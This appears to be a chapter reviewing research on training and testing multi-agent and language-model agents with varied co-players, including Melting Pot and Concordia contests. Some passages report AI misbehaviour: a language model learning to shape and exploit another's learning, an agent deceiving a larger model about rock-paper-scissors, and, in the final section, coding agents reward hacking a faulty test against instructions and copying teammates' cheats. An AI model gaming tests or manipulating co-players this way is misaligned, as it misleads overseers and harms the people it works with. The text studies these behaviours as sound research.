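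| | Reward | 199.5 | 263.6 | 281.1 | 302.9 | – |
| Capture the Flag | Variation | 0 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | Elo rating | 751 | 936 | 1,042 | 1,123 | 1,145 |

Larger populations were more varied in every game. The measure averages over pairs, so adding agents doesn't automatically raise it, and the increase means that agents in larger populations differed more from one another. This is a little surprising in Overcooked, where Strouse and colleagues warned that agents that learn together tend to end up playing the same way. Both observations may be right, since different actions can lead to the same result.

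Performance improved with population size only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and most of the gain came from the first few extra agents. In HarvestPatch, performance varied much less between population sizes than between repeated runs (F = 0.06, p = 1.0).

Larger populations brought no gain in Traffic Navigation either (F = 0.22, p = 1.0), so the difference between mixed-motive games and competitive or common-payoff ones doesn't fully explain when varied co-players help. The agents in Traffic Navigation hardly varied, so they may have had little to learn from one another. In HarvestPatch, however, the agents varied almost as much as in Overcooked. They may have taken different routes to the apples while all being equally greedy, in which case the same way of playing would have worked with all of them.

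The HarvestPatch result is also imprecise. McKee and colleagues ran each population size only five times, and rewards varied so much between runs that a true gain of almost a fifth could have gone undetected. They ran Overcooked 20 times per size, and with only five runs, the gain there would probably not have been statistically significant either. Each of the five HarvestPatch runs used a different map, and the same five maps were used for every population size, so comparing the sizes map by map might have given a clearer answer.

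The choice of test co-players limits the result further. Each HarvestPatch agent played with five agents from another population, trained with the same algorithm on the same map to maximise their own rewards. A self-play agent may cope well with strangers this similar to itself. The test didn't include agents that value the group's reward or scripted players that retaliate, so it gives little evidence of how well population training prepares an agent for either.

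An individual's reward can also mislead in this game. In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues varied the number of training maps. The highest-scoring agents had trained on one map and then joined five players trained on 10,000 maps. The lowest-scoring agents had trained on 10,000 maps and then joined five players trained on one. Perhaps the broadly trained players had learned to leave more apples, which the narrowly trained agents then ate, in which case a high score would partly reflect other players' restraint.

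### Giving agents different preferences

If agents trained to want the same thing don't vary in ways that matter, a designer can train them to want different things. Social value orientation is a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* turns it into an angle. The actual division of rewards in a game has the angle

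*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

which is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° if only the others get anything. Each agent has a target angle and maximises

own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|

where *w* sets how much the division matters to it.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. One game was a version of HarvestPatch, and the other was Cleanup, where apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. In some populations all the agents had the same target. In the others, the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of at most 11.3°. The table gives the average combined reward per group for some of these populations.

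| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Identical | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

The mixed 75° population did impressively in Cleanup, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the researchers didn't train a population of identical agents at 75°. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where the mixed populations did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs in HarvestPatch and trivial in Cleanup.

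Group rewards also don't measure how well an agent copes with new co-players, but the paper reports that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies. When all agents share rewards to the same degree, they can split into fixed roles, with some doing the group's work no matter who else is in the group.

McKee and colleagues later measured how much variety such preferences add. They gave populations of four HarvestPatch agents no social preferences, identical targets of 45°, or targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Expected action variation was 0.30 with no preferences, 0.30 with identical targets and 0.37 with different targets. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but smaller than the increase from 0.36 to 0.49 in the earlier experiment, which doubled the population to eight. Preferences may still be the more useful source of variety because they directly affect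 how an agent treats others, a difference that the measure can't distinguish from a change of route.

### When different preferences call for different responses

A more direct test is whether an agent trained with such co-players does better with strangers. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) trained a purely selfish agent to do well with frozen agents that had different social preferences. It then tested the selfish agent with unfamiliar co-players from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. These included constant cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat players, and players that stop cooperating for good after one or two defections.

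In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the selfish agent learned to adjust to its co-player, and training with varied preferences could improve its results with strangers. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned one fixed way of playing and did poorly with strangers.

The payoffs may explain this. In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 4 each, a player who plays safe gets 2, and one who hunts alone gets 0. An agent does best by hunting with a hunter and playing safe with a cautious player, so if it meets both, it has to tell them apart. In Chicken, two stubborn players both do badly, so an agent does best by being stubborn with a co-player who gives way and giving way to a stubborn one.

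In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent should always defect. To see what different preferences add, we can use the simpler reward formula from this study:

effective reward = own reward × cos *θ* + average reward of the others × sin *θ*

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 cos *θ* + 3 sin *θ*, while defecting gives 5 cos *θ*. Cooperation is therefore better when *θ* is above about 34°. Against a defector, cooperation is better when *θ* is above about 14°.

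| Co-player's angle | Its best move against a cooperator | Its best move against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 14° | Defect | Defect |
| 14° to 34° | Defect | Cooperate |
| 34° to 90° | Cooperate | Cooperate |

No angle in this range makes a player return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Players in the middle group instead defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. A population built this way can therefore include both altruists and egoists but nobody who retaliates, and a selfish agent does best by defecting against them all. The co-players in the experiment played repeatedly, so they could have learned to retaliate, but their preferences alone gave them no reason to.

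*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) randomises agents' social preferences and makes them uncertain, and reports that reciprocity and teams emerge. Uncertainty plausibly contributes to this, because an agent that doesn't know whether a co-player is friendly has to judge from the co-player's behaviour.

### Mixing scripted strategies with learners

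A designer who wants co-players that retaliate can also script them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a pool of scripted and learning co-players. In this version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each game has 100 rounds.

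A learning agent plays half its games with another learner and half with a random "memory-one" strategy, which looks only at the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In tit-for-tat, for example, all five are 0 or 1. The learner remembers the whole game but is not told whom it is playing, so it has to work this out from the other player's moves.

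Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict how a game will continue and chooses moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead. With both methods, learners from the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other, although each agent was maximising only its own reward.

To explain this, the researchers reproduced the process in separate steps. They first trained an agent with only the scripted strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it was facing and switch to a best response within the game. The agent adapts through in-context learning, which means it uses its memory of earlier rounds while the network's weights stay fixed.

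They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping a larger share of the gains. For example, suppose an extorter always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates 80% of the time after the other player cooperates. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 point immediately and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points in the next round. An adaptive player will learn to cooperate every time. It then averages 0.6 points per round, while the extorter averages 1.2.

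The adaptive agent is vulnerable to this pressure because it responds to incentives, whereas a player that always defected would be immune. Flexibility was a similar disadvantage in the bargaining problems of Stastny and colleagues.

In the third step, Weis and colleagues let two extorters train against each other. If two copies of the extorter in the example never changed, they would end up defecting permanently, because a single defection eventually spreads to both sides. But each rewards the other for cooperating, so learning initially pushes both to cooperate more. We can't tell from the example where this ends, because if one player came to cooperate unconditionally, the other would gain by defecting. In the experiment, the PPI agents went on to reach mutual cooperation.

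In the full pool, the scripted players keep rewarding adaptation, adaptation leaves the learners open to extortion, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation.

Two further experiments support this account, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues told the learners whom they were facing, giving them the exact probabilities for a scripted strategy or a marker for another learner. In the other, each learner trained with only one other learner. The first result is more informative because the co-players were as varied as before, but the learners no longer had to work out whom they were playing.

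The second is harder to interpret because removing the scripted players also removed nearly all variety. It therefore doesn't show that the variety has to come from scripts. For PPI, the researchers also prepared the network on games of random moves instead of games between memory-one strategies.

The process isn't fully reliable. In the third step, A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The researchers also tuned the A2C settings separately for each step, so another team might find cooperation harder to reproduce.

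All this evidence comes from a single two-player game of 100 rounds, and the cooperation was between learners trained in the same kind of pool. Weis and colleagues demonstrated extortion against an agent trained only with scripted strategies. It is unclear whether the cooperative agents from the full pool would resist a new extorter, and a designer would need to know this before deploying those agents alongside unfamiliar ones.

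### Changing partners

Learning agents can sometimes provide enough variety without scripted co-players. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, trained populations of 50 selfish agents on four games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents started with varied memory-one strategies and adjusted them to earn more against their current partner. Each agent kept the same partner throughout in one condition and got a randomly chosen partner after every update in the other.

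Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma quickly learned to defect and kept defecting when their partners were fixed. With changing partners, they also moved towards defection at first but later learned to cooperate. They did so consistently in populations of about ten or more. Merrill and McAvoy attribute this to forgiving agents, which keep cooperating after a defection and so give others a chance to return to cooperation.

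In one of the other games, players could give a smaller or a larger gift, and the smaller one produced the greater net benefit. Populations with changing partners settled on the smaller gift, so they weren't just learning to cooperate as much as possible.

Earlier studies found that random partners lead to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest this was because those studies used single rounds, a different learning rule or too little training. Their own result also depends on the starting strategies. When neural networks represented the strategies, populations that started with fairly extreme strategies learned to cooperate, while those that started with evenly spread probabilities usually failed to.

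This sensitivity arises because sampling probabilities evenly doesn't sample behaviour evenly. Merrill and McAvoy drew 100,000 memory-one strategies uniformly at random and mapped them by the rewards they produced against one another, which left much of the edge of the map empty. When they favoured probabilities near 0 and 1, the probabilities were less varied but the strategies covered far more kinds of behaviour.

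Weis and colleagues drew the five probabilities that define each scripted strategy uniformly at random. The chance that all five fall within 0.1 of those for tit-for-tat is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the learning agents rarely met a strategy close to it. The agents still learned to cooperate, but a designer who wants an agent to be ready for clear reciprocators, or for players who never forgive, should add those strategies deliberately.

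### Language models that exploit learners

The experiments so far used small networks trained from scratch. Language models start with habits learned from human text, which might make them more cooperative or easier to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's learning to its own advantage, using gemma-2-2b-it, a very small model, in four two-player games with two options each.

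In ShapeLLM, one copy of a language model is an ordinary learner that updates after every 20-round game. The other copy, the shaper, updates only after five games, so its training rewards it for how its play changes the learner over time. The shaper also sees a running count of past outcomes. In experiments, giving an ordinary learner a similar summary wasn't enough to produce this shaping effect.

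| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent earned much less than the 1 point per round it could have guaranteed by defecting. This is worse than the extortion in the earlier example, where the victim at least gained by giving in. The shaper exploited the way its opponent learned. It cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest.

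In Stag Hunt, the same method helped both players. Ordinary learners settled on the safe option in 90% of runs, while the shaper reliably led its partner to the better outcome. Shaping can therefore help or harm a co-player, depending on whether the shaper gains when the co-player does well. The researchers also got mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after giving the shaper an extra reward for it. When they rewarded the shaper for the two players' combined payoff instead, cooperating became its best choice whatever the opponent did, and the opponent's best reply was to defect.

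Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the opponents by starting them at cooperation rates of roughly 75%, 50% and 25%. They trained a new shaper against each opponent, and every shaper averaged at least 3.95 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method therefore works from several starting points, but no single shaper learned to handle them all. The opponents were all copies of the same model and learned in the same way, so the shapers had no practice with tit-for-tat players or with another shaper, the pairing that produced cooperation in the experiments by Weis and colleagues.

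### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't achieve this. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained in self-play became greedy in all three games tested, even when they started out fairly cooperative.

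The first game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the options renamed A and B so the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second, two players divide hats, books and balls, and both know what each item is worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines which player values the coins more. The players each send a message, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

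If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. Because the roles vary, each player averages 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50. But an honest player has to trust its partner to be honest too when the roles are reversed.

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment roughly uses

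own advantage now + *β* × (sum of own earlier advantages) × (co-player's advantage now)

where recent rounds count more in the sum and *β* sets the strength of the second term. If the agent has lately done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the co-player. If it has done worse, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. This favours reciprocity. The calculation uses the co-player's rewards during training, but the finished agent doesn't need to see them.

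The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in this way with eight random seeds. During training, it played against its current self and saved earlier versions of itself. The table compares its average score in Trust-and-Split with those of two other agents, a greedy one trained on its own rewards and a cooperative one trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Each row shows one agent's scores with the three possible co-players.

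| Agent | With Advantage Alignment | With cooperative agent | With greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |
| Cooperative | 37.1 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Greedy | 30.0 | 50.6 | 27.5 |

The Advantage Alignment agent cooperates fairly well with its own copy and loses little to the greedy agent. With one co-player of each kind, it has the highest average, 37.6 compared with 36.0 for the greedy agent. Adding a second cooperative co-player would put the greedy agent slightly ahead. The Advantage Alignment agent also takes some advantage of the cooperative agent, so its reciprocity isn't entirely fair.

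The researchers then trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a frozen opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more. This is good evidence that a self-interested co-player can't easily exploit the Advantage Alignment agent, although a co-player trained to harm it might behave differently.

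The store of earlier versions mattered most in the game of hats, books and balls. Without it, the average score fell from 111 to 83, which is about what greedy agents earn. But when Piche and colleagues kept the store and removed the reciprocity term, agents became greedy in all three games. The store helped to preserve cooperation in one game but couldn't create it, perhaps because the store of a greedy agent soon fills with greedy versions.

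The method also failed with two of the eight seeds, which ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, in Trust-and-Split, its output became malformed in all three attempts. They didn't try retuning, which might have fixed this.

The trained agents faced a wider range of co-players than the agents in the ShapeLLM study did, including fixed, cooperative, greedy and learning ones. They did not face Advantage Alignment agents from other training runs, because the researchers only paired learned agents that shared a seed. The 41.6 in the table is therefore a self-play score, and like the LOLA agents' scores in the concert game, it may not hold with partners from other runs.

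## Testing agents against unfamiliar groups in mixed-motive games

Most of the mixed-motive experiments so far tested agents with co-players that the same researchers had trained or scripted, usually one at a time. Two public contests instead placed other people's agents in groups of unfamiliar co-players. Both used the approach of Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021.

### The Melting Pot protocol

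Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, build each test, called a scenario, from two parts. The substrate is the physical world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is the set of unfamiliar co-players placed around the focal agents.

Developers may train in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. Their agents never meet the background population before the test, and they don't learn during it, although they can remember what has happened in the current game. Since the agents already know the map and the rules, a low score mostly reflects trouble with the new co-players. The main score counts only the focal players' rewards:

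focal score = (1/*m*) × Σ (reward of focal player *i*)

where *m* is the number of focal players. The test draws each of these players independently from the population that the developer trained, so the developer can't rely on a fixed division of labour. If one agent had learned only to clean the river and another only to pick fruit, the draw might produce two cleaners and no pickers.

Leibo and colleagues call the background players bots. A designer decided how each bot should behave and wrote a reward for it, based on events such as eating an apple or zapping another player. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trained several simple skills and joined them with a short program. One bot, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

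The researchers then trained the bots with reinforcement learning, partly alongside agents likely to resemble future focal agents, so that the bots' behaviour wouldn't break down when they met one. Finally, they watched each candidate play 10 to 30 games with other bots and rejected those that didn't behave as intended. This step checks bots against their designers' intentions, so it can't reveal a kind of behaviour that no designer thought of.

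The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive. It also added roles, so a concert game can include some players who prefer Bach and others who prefer Stravinsky.

### Being in the majority or the minority

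Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or outnumber all others. The cars have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore has two main kinds of test. In a resident test, the focal players are the majority and the strangers are the minority. In a visitor test, the focal players are the minority and may need to adapt to the local conventions.

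The difference can change which agent looks better. Suppose eight players each play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma match against each of the other seven, using the payoffs from earlier sections. The table gives a focal player's average score per match.

| Test | Tit-for-tat | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Resident: seven focal players, one constant cooperator | 30 | 15.7 |
| Resident: seven focal players, one constant defector | 27 | 10 |
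| Visitor: one focal player, seven constant cooperators | 30 | 50 |
| Visitor: one focal player, seven constant defectors | 9 | 10 |

The constant defector wins both visitor tests because it exploits other players' cooperation, but loses both resident tests because it mostly meets copies of itself. Tit-for-tat leads over all four tests, 24 to 21.4, but a suite with more visitor tests than resident tests could put the defector first.

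A third kind of test fills every place in the game with copies of one focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In a game about chemical reactions, one method produced agents that did well in training and with strangers but badly with their own copies. Some had evidently learned a specialised job that depended on others doing the rest.

### Training for the group's reward

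Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on the whole group's reward did worse, on average, in test scenarios than agents trained on their own reward. They trained a selfish and a "prosocial" version of each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms to see whether prosocial training would remedy the problems that selfishness may cause in mixed-motive games.

In Stag Hunt and the concert game, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms scored about as well as selfish ones in training, but in the tests they fell closer to the level of an agent that acts at random. When everyone shares the reward, nobody gains by defecting, so the agents had learned only to cooperate and not how to respond to a defector. Villin and colleagues' worst-case training instead left an agent unprepared for cooperators.

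However, in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Prosocial agents also sometimes failed without being exploited. An agent rewarded for the group's success can learn to stand by while others work, because it gets the reward anyway.

The focal score leaves out the background players' rewards, which were usually higher when the focal agents were prosocial. A developer who cares how an agent affects the people around it might therefore prefer an agent that scores lower on this test. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background players' average reward, and how equally they share it, as secondary measures. Their comparison used only one training run per algorithm in each substrate, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single game.

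It is also unclear how close the best agents came to the highest possible score. The researchers estimated that score by training "exploiter" agents directly on each test scenario. In Clean Up and a game about sharing apples, the exploiters did worse than some agents that had never seen the test, because each exploiter maximised its own reward and together they left the group worse off. In games like these, the scores of selfishly trained exploiters don't show how much a group could have earned.

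Trivedi et al. (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a 2023 competition based on the suite, which drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the contest put its games on a common scale by comparing each entry with the agents tested in Melting Pot 2.0:

contest score = (focal score − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

If the baselines in a scenario ranged from 20 to 60, an entry that earned 70 would score 1.25. A score above 1 means that an entry beat every earlier agent, which is less impressive where those agents were poor. In the 2021 cooking games, for instance, no agent had learned to do better than random play.

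### The Concordia contest

The second contest, in 2024, moved the protocol from grid worlds to conversation. In Concordia, players describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. There were five environments:

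| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to meet at the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to contribute to it |
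| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |

All agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, which was small even then. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered and which questions it considered before acting. Sharing one model kept teams from winning just by paying for a better one, but it also makes the scores weak evidence of what today's models can do.

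There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Scores in each scenario were scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest), and the average was 0.426. Results varied widely by scenario, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline, a "rational" agent. Most of the others were about as good as the baseline or significantly worse, so it seems that much of the entrants' extra code made no difference or lowered their scores.

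The organisers had labelled each environment in advance with the skills they thought it required. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only five environments, though, it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from that of the environment. Only Pub Coordination was labelled "coordination" and only Reality Show was labelled "convention following", so the lower scores for those two skills could be due to other difficulties in those games.

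Before the final, entrants could test their agents on public scenarios. Several reported that their agents scored much higher there than in the final. The organisers suggest that the agents had become too specialised, which is probably part of the reason. But the final also included some uncooperative co-players, while those in the public scenarios were all inclined to cooperate. Some entrants also complained that a change of evaluation model during the contest had disrupted their earlier results. Either change could also have lowered the final scores.

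### What the scenarios covered

The final had 14 new scenarios, which used the same five environments with a different time, place or number of players, so the co-players were again the main novelty. The organisers based the co-players on their intuitions about common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. These choices are sensible, but nobody checked them against records of how people or deployed agents behave in such situations.

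Most scenarios were also "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent could do well only by finding and using opportunities for mutual gain. This makes scores easy to interpret, because a high score shows that the agent found these opportunities. The design also favours agents that cooperate readily. Changing the pool can reverse a ranking, as we saw with the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a final with more exploiters might have had a different winner.

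Resident tests can reward agents that recognise and favour their own copies, and at least two teams tried this. Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting clones, and Sherlock looked for copies of itself and changed its strategy when it found any. They ranked 20th and 23rd out of 26 (the 25 entries and the baseline), so the tactic didn't succeed here. Comparing resident and visitor scores separately would help to reveal cases where it does.

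### How to rank the entries

Some scenarios produce much larger scores than others, so the organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating. Elo uses only wins and losses, and two agents that never met can still be compared by who scored higher in the same scenario. On the usual scale,

expected share of wins for A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The top entry, MegaMind, was rated 1,588 and the lowest 1,412, which implies that MegaMind would come out ahead of the lowest entry 73% of the time. It would come out ahead of the runner-up, rated 1,577, only 52% of the time, so the order near the top is not very meaningful.

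Elo rates each agent's strength with a single number, so it cannot represent cycles. Suppose that three agents compete in three scenarios and finish in the order X, Y, Z in the first, Y, Z, X in the second and Z, X, Y in the third. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two of the three scenarios. Elo would give all three agents the same rating, which wrongly implies that every pair is evenly matched.

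To check how much the results depended on Elo, the organisers added methods from voting theory, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by score. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of scenarios. Ranked pairs accepts the results between pairs of agents in order, from most to least one-sided, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries treats the votes as a zero-sum game in which each side picks an agent, then ranks the agents much as Nash clusters does, starting with those used in equilibrium.

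The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another in a final round. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Elo in final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| FluffyAgent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
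| Rational baseline | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

All four methods ranked MegaMind first or joint first among the 26 agents. But in the final round it had the lowest Elo rating of the six, below the baseline, and the voting methods ranked it fourth. Its predicted share of wins over taehun_cgcal fell from 53% to 32%. Some of this may be chance, but changing the co-players affected MegaMind's position far more than changing the ranking method did. Ananda Kumar's card-playing agents also ranked differently inside and outside their league.

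Voting also has a weakness, because it ignores how much an agent wins by. An agent that does slightly better than a rival in eight of the 14 scenarios and far worse in the other six still wins the vote. No method of combining the results can show how an agent would do with a kind of co-player that the scenarios leave out.

### Language models as co-players

Existing language models can serve as additional co-players. They need no training, can hold open-ended conversations, and are the co-players a new agent will meet in many settings. Two studies from August 2026 give some idea of how varied such a population would be.

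Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked models from four Chinese companies to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the descriptions into programs, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated groups of 12 agents, four with each attitude. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent until only one attitude remained. The table shows how many of 500 simulations ended with only aggressive agents, for three ways of prompting the models.

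| Model | Direct request | Disguised as a real-world situation | Model revises its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from the first column that behaviour depends on the company that built the model, not on the country. Four of the six differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, but the models averaged 5%, the same as four Western models in earlier work. So a tester can't treat models from one country as interchangeable. But the other columns suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as the company. Disguising the game raised the figure for every model and moved Kimi K2.5 from second lowest to second highest.

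The study also measured the variety within each set by sorting the strategies by how often they cooperated. With the direct request, Qwen3-Max showed no variety within any of the three attitudes. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated. Over 1,000 rounds against them, its cooperative strategies averaged 0.999 points per round, and the aggressive ones averaged 1.004. These are exactly the scores if the cooperative player cooperates once, loses that round 5 to 0, and then both defect for the remaining 999 rounds.

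The neutral strategies cooperated at the same rates as the cooperative ones, so in these matches Qwen3-Max's 75 programs behaved like just two players, a constant defector and one that cooperates until the other defects. Programs in the second group might differ in whether they forgive a co-player that returns to cooperation, but a constant defector never does, so these matches did not test this. None of the 75 programs cooperated unconditionally, so a tester who wanted an unconditional cooperator would have had to add one.

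Using many copies of one model is riskier still. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by pairing copies of the same model in single rounds of various games, without communication. Each copy knew that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means the best possible joint result, and −1 means the worst.

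Copies generally did well when they had to make the same choice, because the same option tends to stand out to both. This lowered their scores when they had to choose differently, and several open-weight models scored below −0.5. For example, if two players earn 1 each for choosing different options and nothing otherwise, they earn ½ each on average by tossing coins, while two copies that both pick the first option earn 0. The two commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left them out of the games between teams because of the cost. In those games, most of the smaller models did worse than equilibrium play.

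Testing with a set of copies can therefore make an agent look better or worse at coordinating than it would be with strangers, depending on the game. Self-play scores have the same weakness, and adding more copies doesn't fix it. A population of language models needs different models and different prompts, and testers then need to check that its members behave differently in the game being used. Even then, models trained on similar text may share habits that other co-players lack.

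### Changing one thing about a co-player

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a single co-player's behaviour can matter. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent cheated if it wrote code to return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

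When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These records came from real teams, so a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may simply have tempted the next too. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid wrote the records himself and varied only the number of accepted cheats.

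| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

One cheating teammate made a large difference to all three models. The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because a sentence in the instructions told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, adding only that sentence raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68, so even the "alone" figure depends on a detail of the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, in contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

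Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But copying remained common, and when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

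When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat also reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

Vaid's teammates weren't rivals and had no stake in each other's results, so this isn't a mixed-motive game in the usual sense, but the choice of background population still matters. A tester who surrounded GPT-5.6 Luna with honest teammates would have recorded 4% cheating and might have called the agent safe. It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond faulty programming tests. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

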